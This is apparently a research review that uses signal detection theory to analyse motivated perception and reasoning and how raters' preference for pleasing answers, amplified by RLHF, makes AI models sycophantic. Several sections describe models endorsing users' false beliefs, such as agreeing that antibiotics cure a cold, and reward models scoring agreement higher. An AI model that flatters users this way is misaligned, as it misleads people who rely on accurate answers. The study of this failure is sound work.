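Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, found a bias in the drift when people were following instructions. Sixteen people watched a rapid stream of line patterns and pressed a button when they saw a square in it. In the lenient blocks, the researchers told them to catch as many squares as possible and took three cents from their bonus for each miss. In the strict blocks, they told them to press only when relatively sure and took ten cents for each false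 alarm. A loud, unpleasant tone also followed the penalised errors. The criterion, c, was 0.73 in the strict blocks and −0.13 in the lenient ones, while sensitivity, d′, fell from 2.31 to 2.0.

The drift bias was about zero in the strict blocks (−0.04) and strongly positive in the lenient ones (2.08). For 15 of the 16 people, a model in which the instructions changed the drift bias fitted better than one in which they changed the starting point. Kloosterman and colleagues could not fit a model in which both changed, because participants pressed nothing when they saw no square, which left too few response times to estimate both. Some change in the starting point may therefore have gone undetected.

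Brain activity also changed in lenient blocks. A rhythm that tends to be weaker when visual areas are more excitable was weaker before each trial, and the response to the patterns was stronger afterwards. Stronger responses were associated with a larger drift bias. Kloosterman and colleagues conclude that people can deliberately make their visual cortex more excitable, which pushes the evidence towards "yes". Their participants may have seen more squares, but the experiment did not separately measure what they saw. The result weakens the case for the perceptual interpretation of hope, which relies on the same two kinds of evidence, a bias in the drift and a change in visual areas, because both can appear when people are carrying out an instruction.

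### Where people look

Wolf and colleagues used eye movements to study this question in four experiments with students at the University of Münster. They argue that motivation changes where people look and what they say, but not how the brain interprets what reaches the eye.

In the first experiment, 60 students moved their eyes towards a grey disc, which split into an upper and a lower disc as they did so. Each disc contained visual noise, and half of them also contained a digit. After about a third of a second, one disc remained on the screen and the student had to say whether it had contained a digit. A correct "yes" earned the value of the digit in points, a correct "no" earned five points, and any mistake lost five. One disc mostly had digits above 5 and the other mostly had digits below 5, and the students knew which was which.

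The students were more lenient at the valuable location (c = −0.24) than at the other (−0.09), but the evidence for a difference was weak, with the data only 1.19 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. Each disc was 3 degrees of visual angle from the midline, and the students' eyes landed slightly closer to the valuable one, by 0.3 degrees on average. Students whose eyes landed closer to it had a higher d′ there and a lower d′ at the other disc. Once the researchers adjusted for gaze, the borderline difference in d′ between the locations disappeared. A separate test showed no sign that students were paying more attention to the valuable location before the discs appeared. Gaze is a plausible explanation for the difference in d′, but that difference was uncertain to begin with.

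The points also gave students a reason to be lenient. If 7 is taken as the typical digit at the valuable location, "yes" earns 12 points more than "no" when a digit is present, and "no" earns 10 points more than "yes" when none is. With a d′ of 0.63, the criterion that earns the most points is about −0.3, close to the −0.24 that the students adopted. At the other location, with a typical digit of 3 and a d′ of 0.45, the best criterion is about +0.5, so the students were much too lenient there. Wolf and colleagues point out that accurate answers earned the most, which is true for a student who can see the digit, but one who is unsure does better by leaning toward the answer with more points at stake.

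The second experiment compared people's answers with their eye movements. Twenty students watched two moving dots, one after the other, following each with their eyes, and said which was faster. The eyes follow a dot at roughly the speed it appears to move, so eye speed measures perception independently of the answer. In a block without special rewards, the two measures agreed closely (a correlation of 0.95). In the next block, half of the students earned 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second, and the other half had the opposite rewards.

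The students' reports shifted by 1.75 towards the better-paid dot. On the same scale, their eye movements shifted by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is the most direct evidence so far that a reward can change reports while perception stays the same. But with 20 students, the 95% confidence interval for the eye movements runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so a perceptual bias half as large as the one in reports remains possible.

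The rewards again depended on the answer. A student who had no idea which dot was faster could expect 5 cents from choosing the well-paid dot and half a cent from choosing the other. It was therefore sensible for students to lean towards the well-paid dot even if they didn't see it move faster.

The last two experiments used face-house blends and ambiguous figures, including the B/13 and horse/seal drawings. Sixteen students looked freely at the pictures and pressed a button whenever their interpretation changed. With the blends, their gaze began to move about a third of a second before they reported the change. Wolf and colleagues take this as a sign that looking elsewhere brings on the new interpretation. But pressing a button takes a few tenths of a second, so the interpretation may have changed first. When the researchers asked students to hold on to one interpretation, without mentioning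 eye movements, the students looked at different places depending on which interpretation they were holding.

The fourth experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers decided where people looked. Twenty-four students had to fix their eyes on a chosen point, and the picture vanished after about 0.3 seconds, or sooner if their gaze strayed. A blend seemed evenly balanced at 43% face when they looked between the face's eyes, and at 49% face when they looked at a prominent part of the house. Fixation also influenced what they saw in the ambiguous figures overall and in the B/13 figure (d = 0.85), but the effect for the seal was smaller and not statistically significant (d = 0.34).

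Selective looking could therefore explain some of the classic results on wishful seeing without any change in how the brain interprets a picture. A student hoping for orange juice might look at the part that makes the figure resemble a B. The first experiment suggests that value can draw the gaze, and the last two show that gaze can change what people see. But participants in the last two had nothing to gain from either interpretation, and no single experiment tested whether wanting an answer changes where people look and, as a result, what they report seeing.

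### Does hope work differently from payment?

Most of the evidence for a pure response bias comes from experiments that paid people for particular answers. The case for a perceptual bias comes from Leong and colleagues' experiments on hope, where participants had no reason to adopt the kind of strategy that Kloosterman's or Wolf's participants could use. So the finding that payment doesn't change perception may not apply to hope.

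The response times give this case a little more support. When Leong and colleagues sorted answers from fastest to slowest, the effect of hope was largest in the fastest fifth and smaller, but still visible, in the slowest. A head start alone would have left no effect among the slowest answers. The effect of hope therefore falls between that of a pure head start and that of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which stayed about the same at all speeds. But the earlier objection that a response bias can grow during the decision still applies.

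The lack of eye-movement data, which Sharot pointed out, is a more serious gap. In the 2019 experiment, each picture stayed on the screen for up to four seconds, long enough to look around it. Someone hoping for a face could have spent more time looking at its eyes. That would have made the picture look more like a face, sped up the evidence for "face" and produced more face-like activity in visual areas, without any change in how the brain interpreted the same input. Leong and colleagues checked whether biased participants were less attentive in general, and found no relationship between bias and performance on a separate, very easy task (a correlation of −0.12). But participants could have been fully attentive and still looked mostly at the part of the picture they liked.

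A response bias is well established when people are paid for an answer. When they only hope for an outcome, a response bias combined with selective looking could explain the results without a deeper change in perception, but the results don't rule out such a change. A better test would offer a prize that doesn't depend on the answer, keep people's gaze fixed and ask them to reproduce what they saw, but none of these experiments did all three.

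### Why the difference matters for collecting ratings

If raters see an answer's weaknesses and approve it anyway, clearer instructions or better incentives might be enough to correct this. Kloosterman and colleagues used a short instruction, penalties of a few cents and an unpleasant noise to move the criterion by 0.86, at least five times the shift that hope produced in Leong and colleagues' first experiment. But incentives may not work, since Leong and colleagues' participants leaned towards what they hoped for even though it lost them money. The loss was so small that they had little reason to notice it, and a larger reward for accuracy might have worked better.

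Instructions would help much less against a perceptual bias. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues told students in the illusion group to ignore the arrowheads and judge only the line, but the arrowheads still changed both their decisions and the lengths they reproduced. If pleasing answers looked better supported to a rater in the same way, she could honestly follow every instruction and still accept too many of them.

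If raters look at evidence selectively, the rating process should control what they inspect. Suppose the user with a cold reads that antibiotics will work in three days, feels relieved and never opens the medical page that the assistant linked to. Asking her to be stricter may not help, because she has seen nothing that counts against the answer. It would make more sense to show her the relevant passage beside the claim and have her read both before she rates. The choice of passage would matter, because Wolf and colleagues' students also became biased when the researchers chose where they looked. A rater who sees only the objections could become too strict, so she would need to see the evidence on both sides.

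## Does the same shift appear when people judge claims and arguments?

A student who says whether a picture shows a face or a scene has all the evidence in front of her. Someone who judges a claim also has to recall what she knows, weigh the reasons for and against, and decide when she has checked enough. Wanting a particular answer could affect any of these steps, and psychologists call the result motivated reasoning. Participants in the studies below judged students, medical results, factories, news headlines and pay decisions, but not AI answers.

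### Asking for more evidence when the news is bad

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez studied how much evidence people want before they accept an unwelcome conclusion. The blog Decision Science News describes an experiment in which volunteers judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. Most of the information was unflattering, and the volunteers could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, looking for something nice to say about him.

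In another experiment, volunteers tested themselves for an enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that, unknown to them, never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Volunteers with the bad result took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it.

Both results look like a stricter criterion for unwelcome conclusions. But the evidence pointed the same way for everyone, so nobody can calculate d′ or c, as with the ambiguous B/13 figure. Bad news may also be more surprising than good news. Someone who feels healthy has good reason to double-check a test that says she is ill, whether or not she minds the result.

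Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explains how a wish could have this effect on people who are trying to be reasonable. She argues that they try to justify the conclusion they want in a way that would convince a neutral observer, but the wish influences which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind. A student who wants to do well at university may remember her successes more readily than her failures and conclude in good faith that she will succeed, without noticing that she also knows things that support the opposite conclusion. If she can't find a plausible justification, she has to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

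If Kunda is right, wanting a claim to be true should sway people most when justifications are easy to find. A reader who wants to believe an AI answer could rely on the fluent reasons it comes with instead of finding her own.

Kunda also reviews experiments in which people had no favourite conclusion but learned they would have to defend their judgment to others. They reasoned more carefully and relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned this before they saw the information. This fits her view that motives influence how people take in evidence, as well as the answer they give at the end.

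### A game with two factories

Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, ran an experiment that removes the problem of surprise. They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed results from 84. In each of 80 rounds, participants watched televisions and telephones move along a conveyor belt on the screen. They could watch as long as they liked before deciding whether they were in a television factory, where 60% of the items were televisions, or a telephone factory, where 60% were telephones.

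The researchers randomly assigned each participant an investment in one of two types of factory. Participants won points whenever they were in that type and lost points whenever they were in the other. These points did not depend on their answers, and the researchers checked that participants understood this. Participants also won points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones. Both types of factory were equally likely.

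Participants still tended to judge that they were seeing the factory they hoped for. They mistook 31% of undesirable factories for desirable ones, but only 25% of desirable factories for undesirable ones. They also watched fewer items before giving the answer they wanted, and a weaker majority was enough to convince them of it. A second experiment with 92 people showed the same pattern.

If "desirable" counts as "yes", these error rates give a d′ of about 1.18 and a c of about −0.09. The shift is close in size to the 0.10 to 0.15 that Leong and colleagues found with pictures. It is also small in practical terms, because the share of televisions at which a participant was equally likely to give either answer differed by about 2.5 percentage points between those who had invested in televisions and those who had invested in telephones.

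Gesiarz and colleagues also fitted the drift diffusion model. As in the picture experiments, the version that fit best included both a head start and a push in the drift. Participants began 51.2% of the way to the welcome answer, almost the same as in Leong and colleagues' first experiment. The estimates showed the push in 87% of participants and the head start in 62%. Gesiarz and colleagues suggest that people may have paid more attention to the items they hoped to see or remembered them better.

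People don't always lean towards good news. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* reports a similar game in which some participants were expecting a stressful social event. They needed weaker evidence than the others to reach an undesirable conclusion, but about the same evidence to reach a desirable one. An anxious user might accept an alarming answer too easily.

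### Why stopping early can also lower d′

A person who stops early has less information, so she may become worse at telling the two factories apart. For a participant who watches n items and then goes with the majority, d′ is roughly:

d′ = 0.41 × √n

The number 0.41 is the difference between the two factories' shares of televisions (0.2) divided by the standard deviation of a single item (0.49). Her d′ rises from about 1.2 after 9 items, when she is right 73% of the time, to about 2.0 after 25 items, when she is right 85% of the time.

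In the real game, participants chose when to stop. Suppose a participant keeps a running count and answers once one kind of item leads the other by a certain number. The table shows what happens if she requires different leads for the welcome and the unwelcome answer.

| Lead needed for welcome answer | Lead needed for unwelcome answer | Average items watched | Desirable factories called desirable | Undesirable factories called desirable | d′ | c |
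|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 13.4 | 84% | 16% | 1.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.7 | 90% | 27% | 1.92 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.3 | 88% | 39% | 1.45 | −0.45 |

In the second row, she needs less evidence to give the welcome answer and correspondingly more to give the unwelcome one. Her criterion shifts, but her d′ hardly changes. In the third row, she relaxes her standard for the welcome answer and keeps the same standard for the unwelcome one. She now watches about half as many items, and her d′ falls by a quarter along with the criterion.

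The same could happen to a rater who checks AI answers. If she approves a pleasing answer after finding one source that supports it, but needs several objections before she rejects it, she will accept more wrong answers because her threshold is lower and she has learned less about each answer. Her measured d′ would be low even though she could have told the answers apart by reading further.

Gesiarz and colleagues found little sign of such a loss in their game. Slower answers were more accurate, but welcome and unwelcome answers did not differ significantly in accuracy. Based on the average error rates, about 71% of welcome answers and 74% of unwelcome ones were right. The shift was small, so a large difference in accuracy would have been surprising. Every participant in the main experiment had invested in one of the factories, so the results cannot show whether having a favourite lowered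 d′ overall.

### True and false headlines

News headlines are closer to what people read when they rate AI answers. Researchers can show readers a mix of true and false headlines that favour each political party, then calculate d′ and c separately for headlines that suit a reader's politics and those that do not. If c is lower for the headlines that suit the reader's politics, researchers usually call this partisan bias.

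In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies with about 3,400 participants in total. People had a lower threshold for accepting congenial headlines, a difference close to medium-sized by the usual conventions in psychology. They were also slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines were congenial, the opposite of what one would expect if wishes made people worse at this.

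Participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Batailler and colleagues found that people with higher scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones (a higher d′), but their judgments showed no less partisan bias. Choosing raters who think carefully might therefore improve discrimination without removing the bias. But the original studies used few headlines, so the results may partly depend on which ones the researchers picked.

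In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke showed people 60 headlines without their sources, so that readers could not rely on their trust or distrust of the publisher. In the first experiment, 185 American Democrats and Republicans judged whether each headline was true, and 188 others said whether they would share it online. Half of the headlines on each side were true.

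People who judged whether the headlines were true had a much lower criterion for congenial ones. The average difference was about 1.2 times its standard deviation between people, so most participants must have leaned the same way. d′ did not differ significantly. Across their four experiments, with 2,423 people, Gawronski and colleagues found that partisan bias predicted who believed or shared false headlines better than truth sensitivity did.

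Participants asked what they would share were much stricter overall than those asked what was true, and their d′ was much lower, meaning that their answers depended far less on whether a headline was true. Their partisan bias was about the same. A thumbs-up button may be more like the sharing question, since users can click it because they like an answer, without considering whether it is correct. Gawronski and colleagues did not test this.

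Findings from other studies are more consistent for the criterion than for d′. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that readers were more likely to call congenial headlines true, but congeniality had no clear effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Time pressure reduced that ability but left their partisan bias unchanged. *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024), which covers three experiments with 961 people in the United States and Britain, reports a strong bias towards claims that matched people's attitudes to the vaccines, but the ability to tell true claims from false ones also varied with those attitudes.

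Where studies find a difference in d′ between congenial and uncongenial headlines, it is small and its direction varies. *Hungarian, lazy, and biased* found slightly better discrimination for congenial headlines in a representative Hungarian sample. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Democrats had a higher d′ than Republicans on both pro-Democrat and pro-Republican headlines, but their lead was larger on the pro-Republican ones, so each party did worse relative to the other on headlines that suited it.

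*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truth sensitivity, a person's overall threshold for believing claims, and partisan bias, which is the difference between their thresholds for congenial and uncongenial claims. A rater with a positive average c is strict overall but could still accept pleasing answers on weaker evidence than unpleasant ones, so her average c is not enough to detect this bias.

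### Judging whether a decision was fair

Headlines are tied to political loyalties. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues instead built a task in which they controlled what counted as a correct answer. Participants first learned from examples that a company's employees deserved a raise if their three scores averaged above 3.5. They then saw 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged the decisions they suspected were biased. A decision that broke the rule was a signal, and one that followed it was noise.

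In the first study, the 247 participants were more willing to flag a refusal than a raise, whether or not the decision followed the rule. The criterion was 0.52 lower for refusals, while d′ differed by 0.05, which was not statistically significant. In a larger study of 487 people, the criterion differed by 0.41 and d′ by 0.07. This d′ difference was significant, so people were slightly better at spotting unfair refusals than unfair raises. A smaller study could easily have missed it, and its results would have suggested that only the criterion had changed.

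In the final study, Jakob and colleagues removed the panel and asked people to award the raises themselves. When the scores left room for doubt, participants tended to grant the raise, and this tendency was about as strong as the earlier tendency to flag refusals. This suggests that people may have flagged refusals because they thought more employees deserved a raise, rather than because harm made them suspect discrimination. A lower threshold for refusals could also be sensible, because overlooking an unfair refusal does more harm than questioning a fair one.

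A rater of AI answers could have a similar bias. She may approve a friendly answer before considering any evidence about whether it is correct, because she has a generous idea of what counts as a good answer. Her criterion would be low, but it would be misleading to say she had weighed the evidence too lightly.

Jakob and colleagues' results show that expectations can move the criterion, but not how wishes affect it, because participants had no stake in the outcome. Participants were more ready to flag decisions that fitted the familiar pattern of women missing out on raises and men getting raises they didn't deserve. This tendency was strongest when the panel favoured men, weaker when it favoured neither sex, and close to zero when it favoured women. The study that could test for an effect on d′ found no sign of one.

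### Could it be prior belief instead of a wish?

Expectations are a serious problem for the headline studies, because people usually both expect and hope that claims that suit their politics are true. Suppose a Democrat thinks that 70% of pro-Democrat headlines are true but only 30% of pro-Republican ones. If her d′ is 1 and she only wants to be right, the formula for the best criterion gives −0.85 for pro-Democrat headlines and +0.85 for pro-Republican ones. Her expectations alone would then lead her to accept 64% of false pro-Democrat headlines and 9% of false pro-Republican ones.

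Her beliefs would be wrong for Gawronski and colleagues' headlines, because half the headlines on each side were true. But the instructions described them only as politically relevant statements gathered on the internet, so she would have no obvious reason to change her mind. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* acknowledges that it is unclear whether partisan bias comes from motivation or from making the best use of prior knowledge. Batailler and colleagues point out that people may treat a claim's agreement with their existing beliefs as a sign that it is true, which would produce the same shift in c.

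This objection is old. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning by what people already believed and expected. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, renew the challenge by comparing people's judgments with those of an ideal reasoner. They discuss experiments from the 1960s that resemble the factory game. Participants saw chips drawn from one of two bags, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and judged which bag it was. They had no reason to prefer either bag, but they still changed their minds less than the evidence justified.

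A person who clings to a welcome belief may therefore just be slow to give up any belief. Part of this slowness may come from how psychologists measure it, since Hahn and Harris note that random error in people's judgments can make them look too cautious. They also report that people often stop gathering information too soon even when they have no preferred conclusion, possibly because small samples tend to exaggerate differences and so make them easier to see. Early stopping is therefore evidence of a wish's influence only if people stop earlier for the conclusion they want.

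Random assignment largely answers the objection. In the factory game, chance decided whether a participant hoped for televisions or telephones, so her earlier beliefs about factories cannot explain why she leaned towards her own investment. Leong and colleagues also assigned the bets on faces and scenes at random. If participants in these experiments came to expect the outcome they wanted, wanting it probably caused the expectation.

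Another possible explanation for the factory game results is that participants who had invested in televisions were simply thinking about televisions. Leong and colleagues used the opponent's bets to guard against a similar problem, but the main factory experiment had no comparable check.

The studies of headlines show a larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. Gawronski and colleagues found a shift in truth judgments of about 1.2 times its standard deviation between people, compared with about 0.5 for the difference between the two error rates in the factory game. Political wishes may be stronger than a wish for a few points in a game, but some of the extra effect probably comes from prior beliefs.

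Ratings of AI answers have the same problem. The user with a cold hopes antibiotics will cure it, but she also believed they would before she asked. A paid rater who shares her mistaken belief could approve the answer without hoping it is true. To measure the effect of hope, a researcher would have to vary what raters hope for while keeping their beliefs the same, as Gesiarz and colleagues did with factories.

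## What does a preference for pleasing answers do to pairwise comparisons and to the model trained on them?

Suppose the user with a cold sees two answers instead of one. One agrees that antibiotics will clear up her cold in three days, and the other explains that they won't work. This is a mixed pair, a comparison between an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. A comparison has no threshold for saying yes, so whether leniency can still do harm depends on whether the user is lenient towards both answers or only towards the one she likes.

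### Why comparing two answers removes only some of the bias

Researchers on perception have long used comparisons to avoid the influence of the criterion. In a typical experiment, a faint signal appears in one of two intervals and the observer says which one. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, report that most laboratories prefer this to yes-or-no questions because they worry more about the criterion than about the extra trials comparisons need.

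The same reasoning works for AI answers. Suppose a rater's evidence averages 0 for wrong answers and d′ for correct ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and she chooses whichever answer has the stronger evidence. The difference between the two averages d′. If they vary independently, it has a standard deviation of √2, so:

P(choose correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the inverse of the function z and turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. With d′ = 1, the rater chooses the correct answer 76% of the time. A generous rater who credits every answer with an extra 0.5 makes the same choices, because both answers gain the same amount.

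Now suppose she gives the extra credit only to the pleasing answer. The desirability weight, b, is the size of that credit in units of d′. It counts against the correct answer when that answer is the displeasing one, and in its favour when it is the pleasing one:

P(choose correct, displeasing) = Φ((d′ − b)/√2)

P(choose correct, pleasing) = Φ((d′ + b)/√2)

The table gives the results for d′ = 1. The last column assumes that the pleasing answer is correct in half of the pairs.

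| b | Correct answer wins when displeasing | Correct answer wins when pleasing | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 82% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 86% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 96% | 66% |

With b = 0.5, overall accuracy falls by about one point, so a company that checked only overall accuracy would barely notice. But the rater now rejects 36% of displeasing correct answers, up from 24%. With b = 1.5, she chooses the pleasing wrong answer 64% of the time.

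Participants in the experiments on hope did not compare AI answers, so the experiments give only a rough idea of how large b might be. If the criterion differed as much between pleasing and displeasing answers as it did between the two hopes in Leong and colleagues' first experiment, b would be about 0.2 to 0.3.

*The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that people who choose between two items can also favour one position, such as the first. The arithmetic for this bias is the same as for b. A rater with d′ = 1 who credits the first answer with an extra 0.5 chooses the correct answer 86% of the time when it comes first and 64% when it comes second. A company can stop position bias from favouring any kind of answer by shuffling the order, but this doesn't change b, because an answer is just as pleasing in either position.

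### From choices to scores

The formulas above are a case of a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Reward models usually rely on a close relative, the Bradley-Terry model. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives both, here in slightly different notation:

Thurstone: P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Bradley-Terry: P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

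In Thurstone's model, μ is an item's average strength and σ is how much its apparent strength varies. Setting σ to 1 for both items gives the √2 above. In the Bradley-Terry model, r is the item's score, which for an AI answer is its reward. The models differ in the curve that turns a difference in strength into a probability (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The curves are very similar, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the resulting estimates as nearly identical, so it matters little that the rater here follows Thurstone's model while the reward model follows Bradley and Terry's.

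In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. With b = 1.5, the pleasing wrong answer wins 63.8% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(0.638/0.362) = 0.57. With b = 0.5, it wins 36.2% of the time, so its reward is lower by 0.57. In both cases, the reward model accurately reflects the rater's preferences.

### How training enlarges a small gap

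Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. In the last step of RLHF, developers usually train the assistant to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving too far from the model it started as. If training reaches its ideal end point, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. It is unrelated to the β in the formula for the best criterion.

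Suppose that, when a user has a false belief, the starting model writes a pleasing wrong answer with probability s and a correction the rest of the time. To keep the example simple, suppose also that all the pleasing wrong answers have the same reward and all the corrections have the same reward, with a gap of g between them. The share of pleasing wrong answers after training is then:

new share = s × e^(βg) / (s × e^(βg) + 1 − s)

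With s = 30%, g = 0.57 and β = 5, the odds of a pleasing wrong answer rise about 17-fold and its share rises to 88%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of b, again with d′ = 1.

| b | Pleasing wrong answer wins | Reward gap, g | Share after training, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | −1.15 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 36% | −0.57 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 64% | +0.57 | 88% |
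| 2 | 76% | +1.15 | 99% |

A rater with b = 0.5 is clearly biased towards pleasing answers, but training on her choices almost eliminates the pleasing wrong answers because she still chooses the correction more than half the time, and training amplifies the majority preference. The result reverses only when b exceeds d′, and then it changes abruptly.

A β of 5 is mild compared with what developers typically use. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the same formula in terms of the size of the penalty, 1/β, and report that developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes β between 10 and 100. If two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one of them, a β of 10 makes the model give that answer 99.9999% of the time. Their result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO),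 a common method that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Narrow majorities can matter too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, an answer that 51% of raters prefer would completely displace the other. With the penalty, a pleasing wrong answer that wins 51% of comparisons would go from a 30% share to 39% at β = 10 and to 96% at β = 100. These figures describe the ideal end point, which real training only approximates. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons might also not detect such a slight preference.

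### When does the trained model inherit the raters' bias?

Shapira and colleagues don't need the assumption that all answers of one kind have the same reward. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be its reward. They prove that:

change in the share of endorsing answers = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and Z is the average of e^(βr). Both are calculated over the answers the starting model would write. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when endorsing answers are over-represented among those training favours most.

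The covariance also depends on how often the starting model endorses false beliefs, and it is small when the model almost always corrects the user. In the example, s was 30%. If it had been 1%, the same gap of 0.57 and the same β would have raised the share to 15% instead of 88%.

When β is small, sycophancy increases if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace this reward gap to raters' choices in mixed pairs, the only pairs that compare the two kinds of answer directly. They calculate the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer in each mixed pair, then average these values to get the mixed-pair bias statistic, B. With unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry model, B equals the reward gap. In the example, B is 0.57 when b is 1.5.

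Shapira and colleagues' condition can be restated in terms of d′ and b, which they do not use. If B is calculated with Thurstone's curve instead, it equals (b − d′)/√2, which is positive exactly when b is larger than d′.

A positive B indicates a leaning towards the user's view, not towards one side of a debate. Raters could favour agreement both with a user who thinks a policy is a disaster and with one who thinks it is a triumph, and the reward model would learn to flatter both. A positive B also doesn't prove that raters wanted the answer to be true. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may like the more supportive answer, or may share the user's misconception (they conjecture that this is more common when the person who asks also rates). In signal detection terms, a rater who shares the misconception has a negative d′, because her evidence favours the wrong answer. A rater with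 d′ = −0.5 and no wish (b = 0) chooses the correction 36% of the time, as does one with d′ = 1 and b = 1.5.

Counting wins in mixed pairs isn't enough to predict the outcome either. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten endorsing answers beat a typical correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than the correction's because the absurd ones score so badly. Very gentle training would make the assistant slightly less sycophantic. Stronger training, at β = 5, would drop the absurd answers, favour the plausible ones and raise the endorsing share from 30% to about 75%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward gap can be negative despite a high win rate, and that the effect of training can change direction as β grows.

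The raters' choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Raters might prefer one answer to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. They also show how large B must be to guarantee a positive gap. Any B above 0.22 is enough if all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average.

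### What public reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They took questions from public tests of factual knowledge and added a hint of what the user believed. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says she thinks it can but isn't sure. In other prompts, the user challenged an answer the model had already given. A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

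On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This happened slightly more often when the prompt challenged an earlier answer than when it hinted at a belief. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

This also means that the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so they had not simply learned to favour agreement. The 30–40% may overstate the problem. The instruction to support the user could have made answers warmer and more confident, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some prompts also contained no false belief to correct. One of the three shown in detail asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The experiment shows that reward models sometimes favour agreement, but it does not show that raters' preference for pleasing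 answers caused this, because it did not measure the raters' own choices in mixed pairs.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the gap predicts what happens when a system optimises for reward. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If all answers of a kind had the same reward, even a tiny gap would determine which kind was returned whenever both were present. For example, if each answer had a 30% chance of being a pleasing wrong one, best-of-8 would return a pleasing wrong answer 94% of the time when those answers had the higher reward, and almost never when corrections did. Real rewards vary within each kind, so the share of pleasing wrong answers returned should change more gradually with the gap.

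As predicted, sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and decreased on the others. This partly follows from the method, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. But the gap was measured on answers by a different language model, so it did carry over from one model's writing to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

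### Sycophancy that no rater asked for

Most sycophancy may begin before models are trained on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Once the models had been trained to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

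This is good evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy in general, but much weaker evidence about the effect of pleased raters, because AI systems produced the preferences for at least two of the three models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that a GPT model judged the answers for Tülu 3 and about half of the pairs for OLMo 3. In most of the remaining OLMo 3 pairs, a large model wrote every "chosen" answer and a much smaller one wrote every "rejected" answer. A human rater's hopes could have had little influence under either method. The results are also consistent with the theorems, which predict an increase in sycophancy only when the reward favours agreement.

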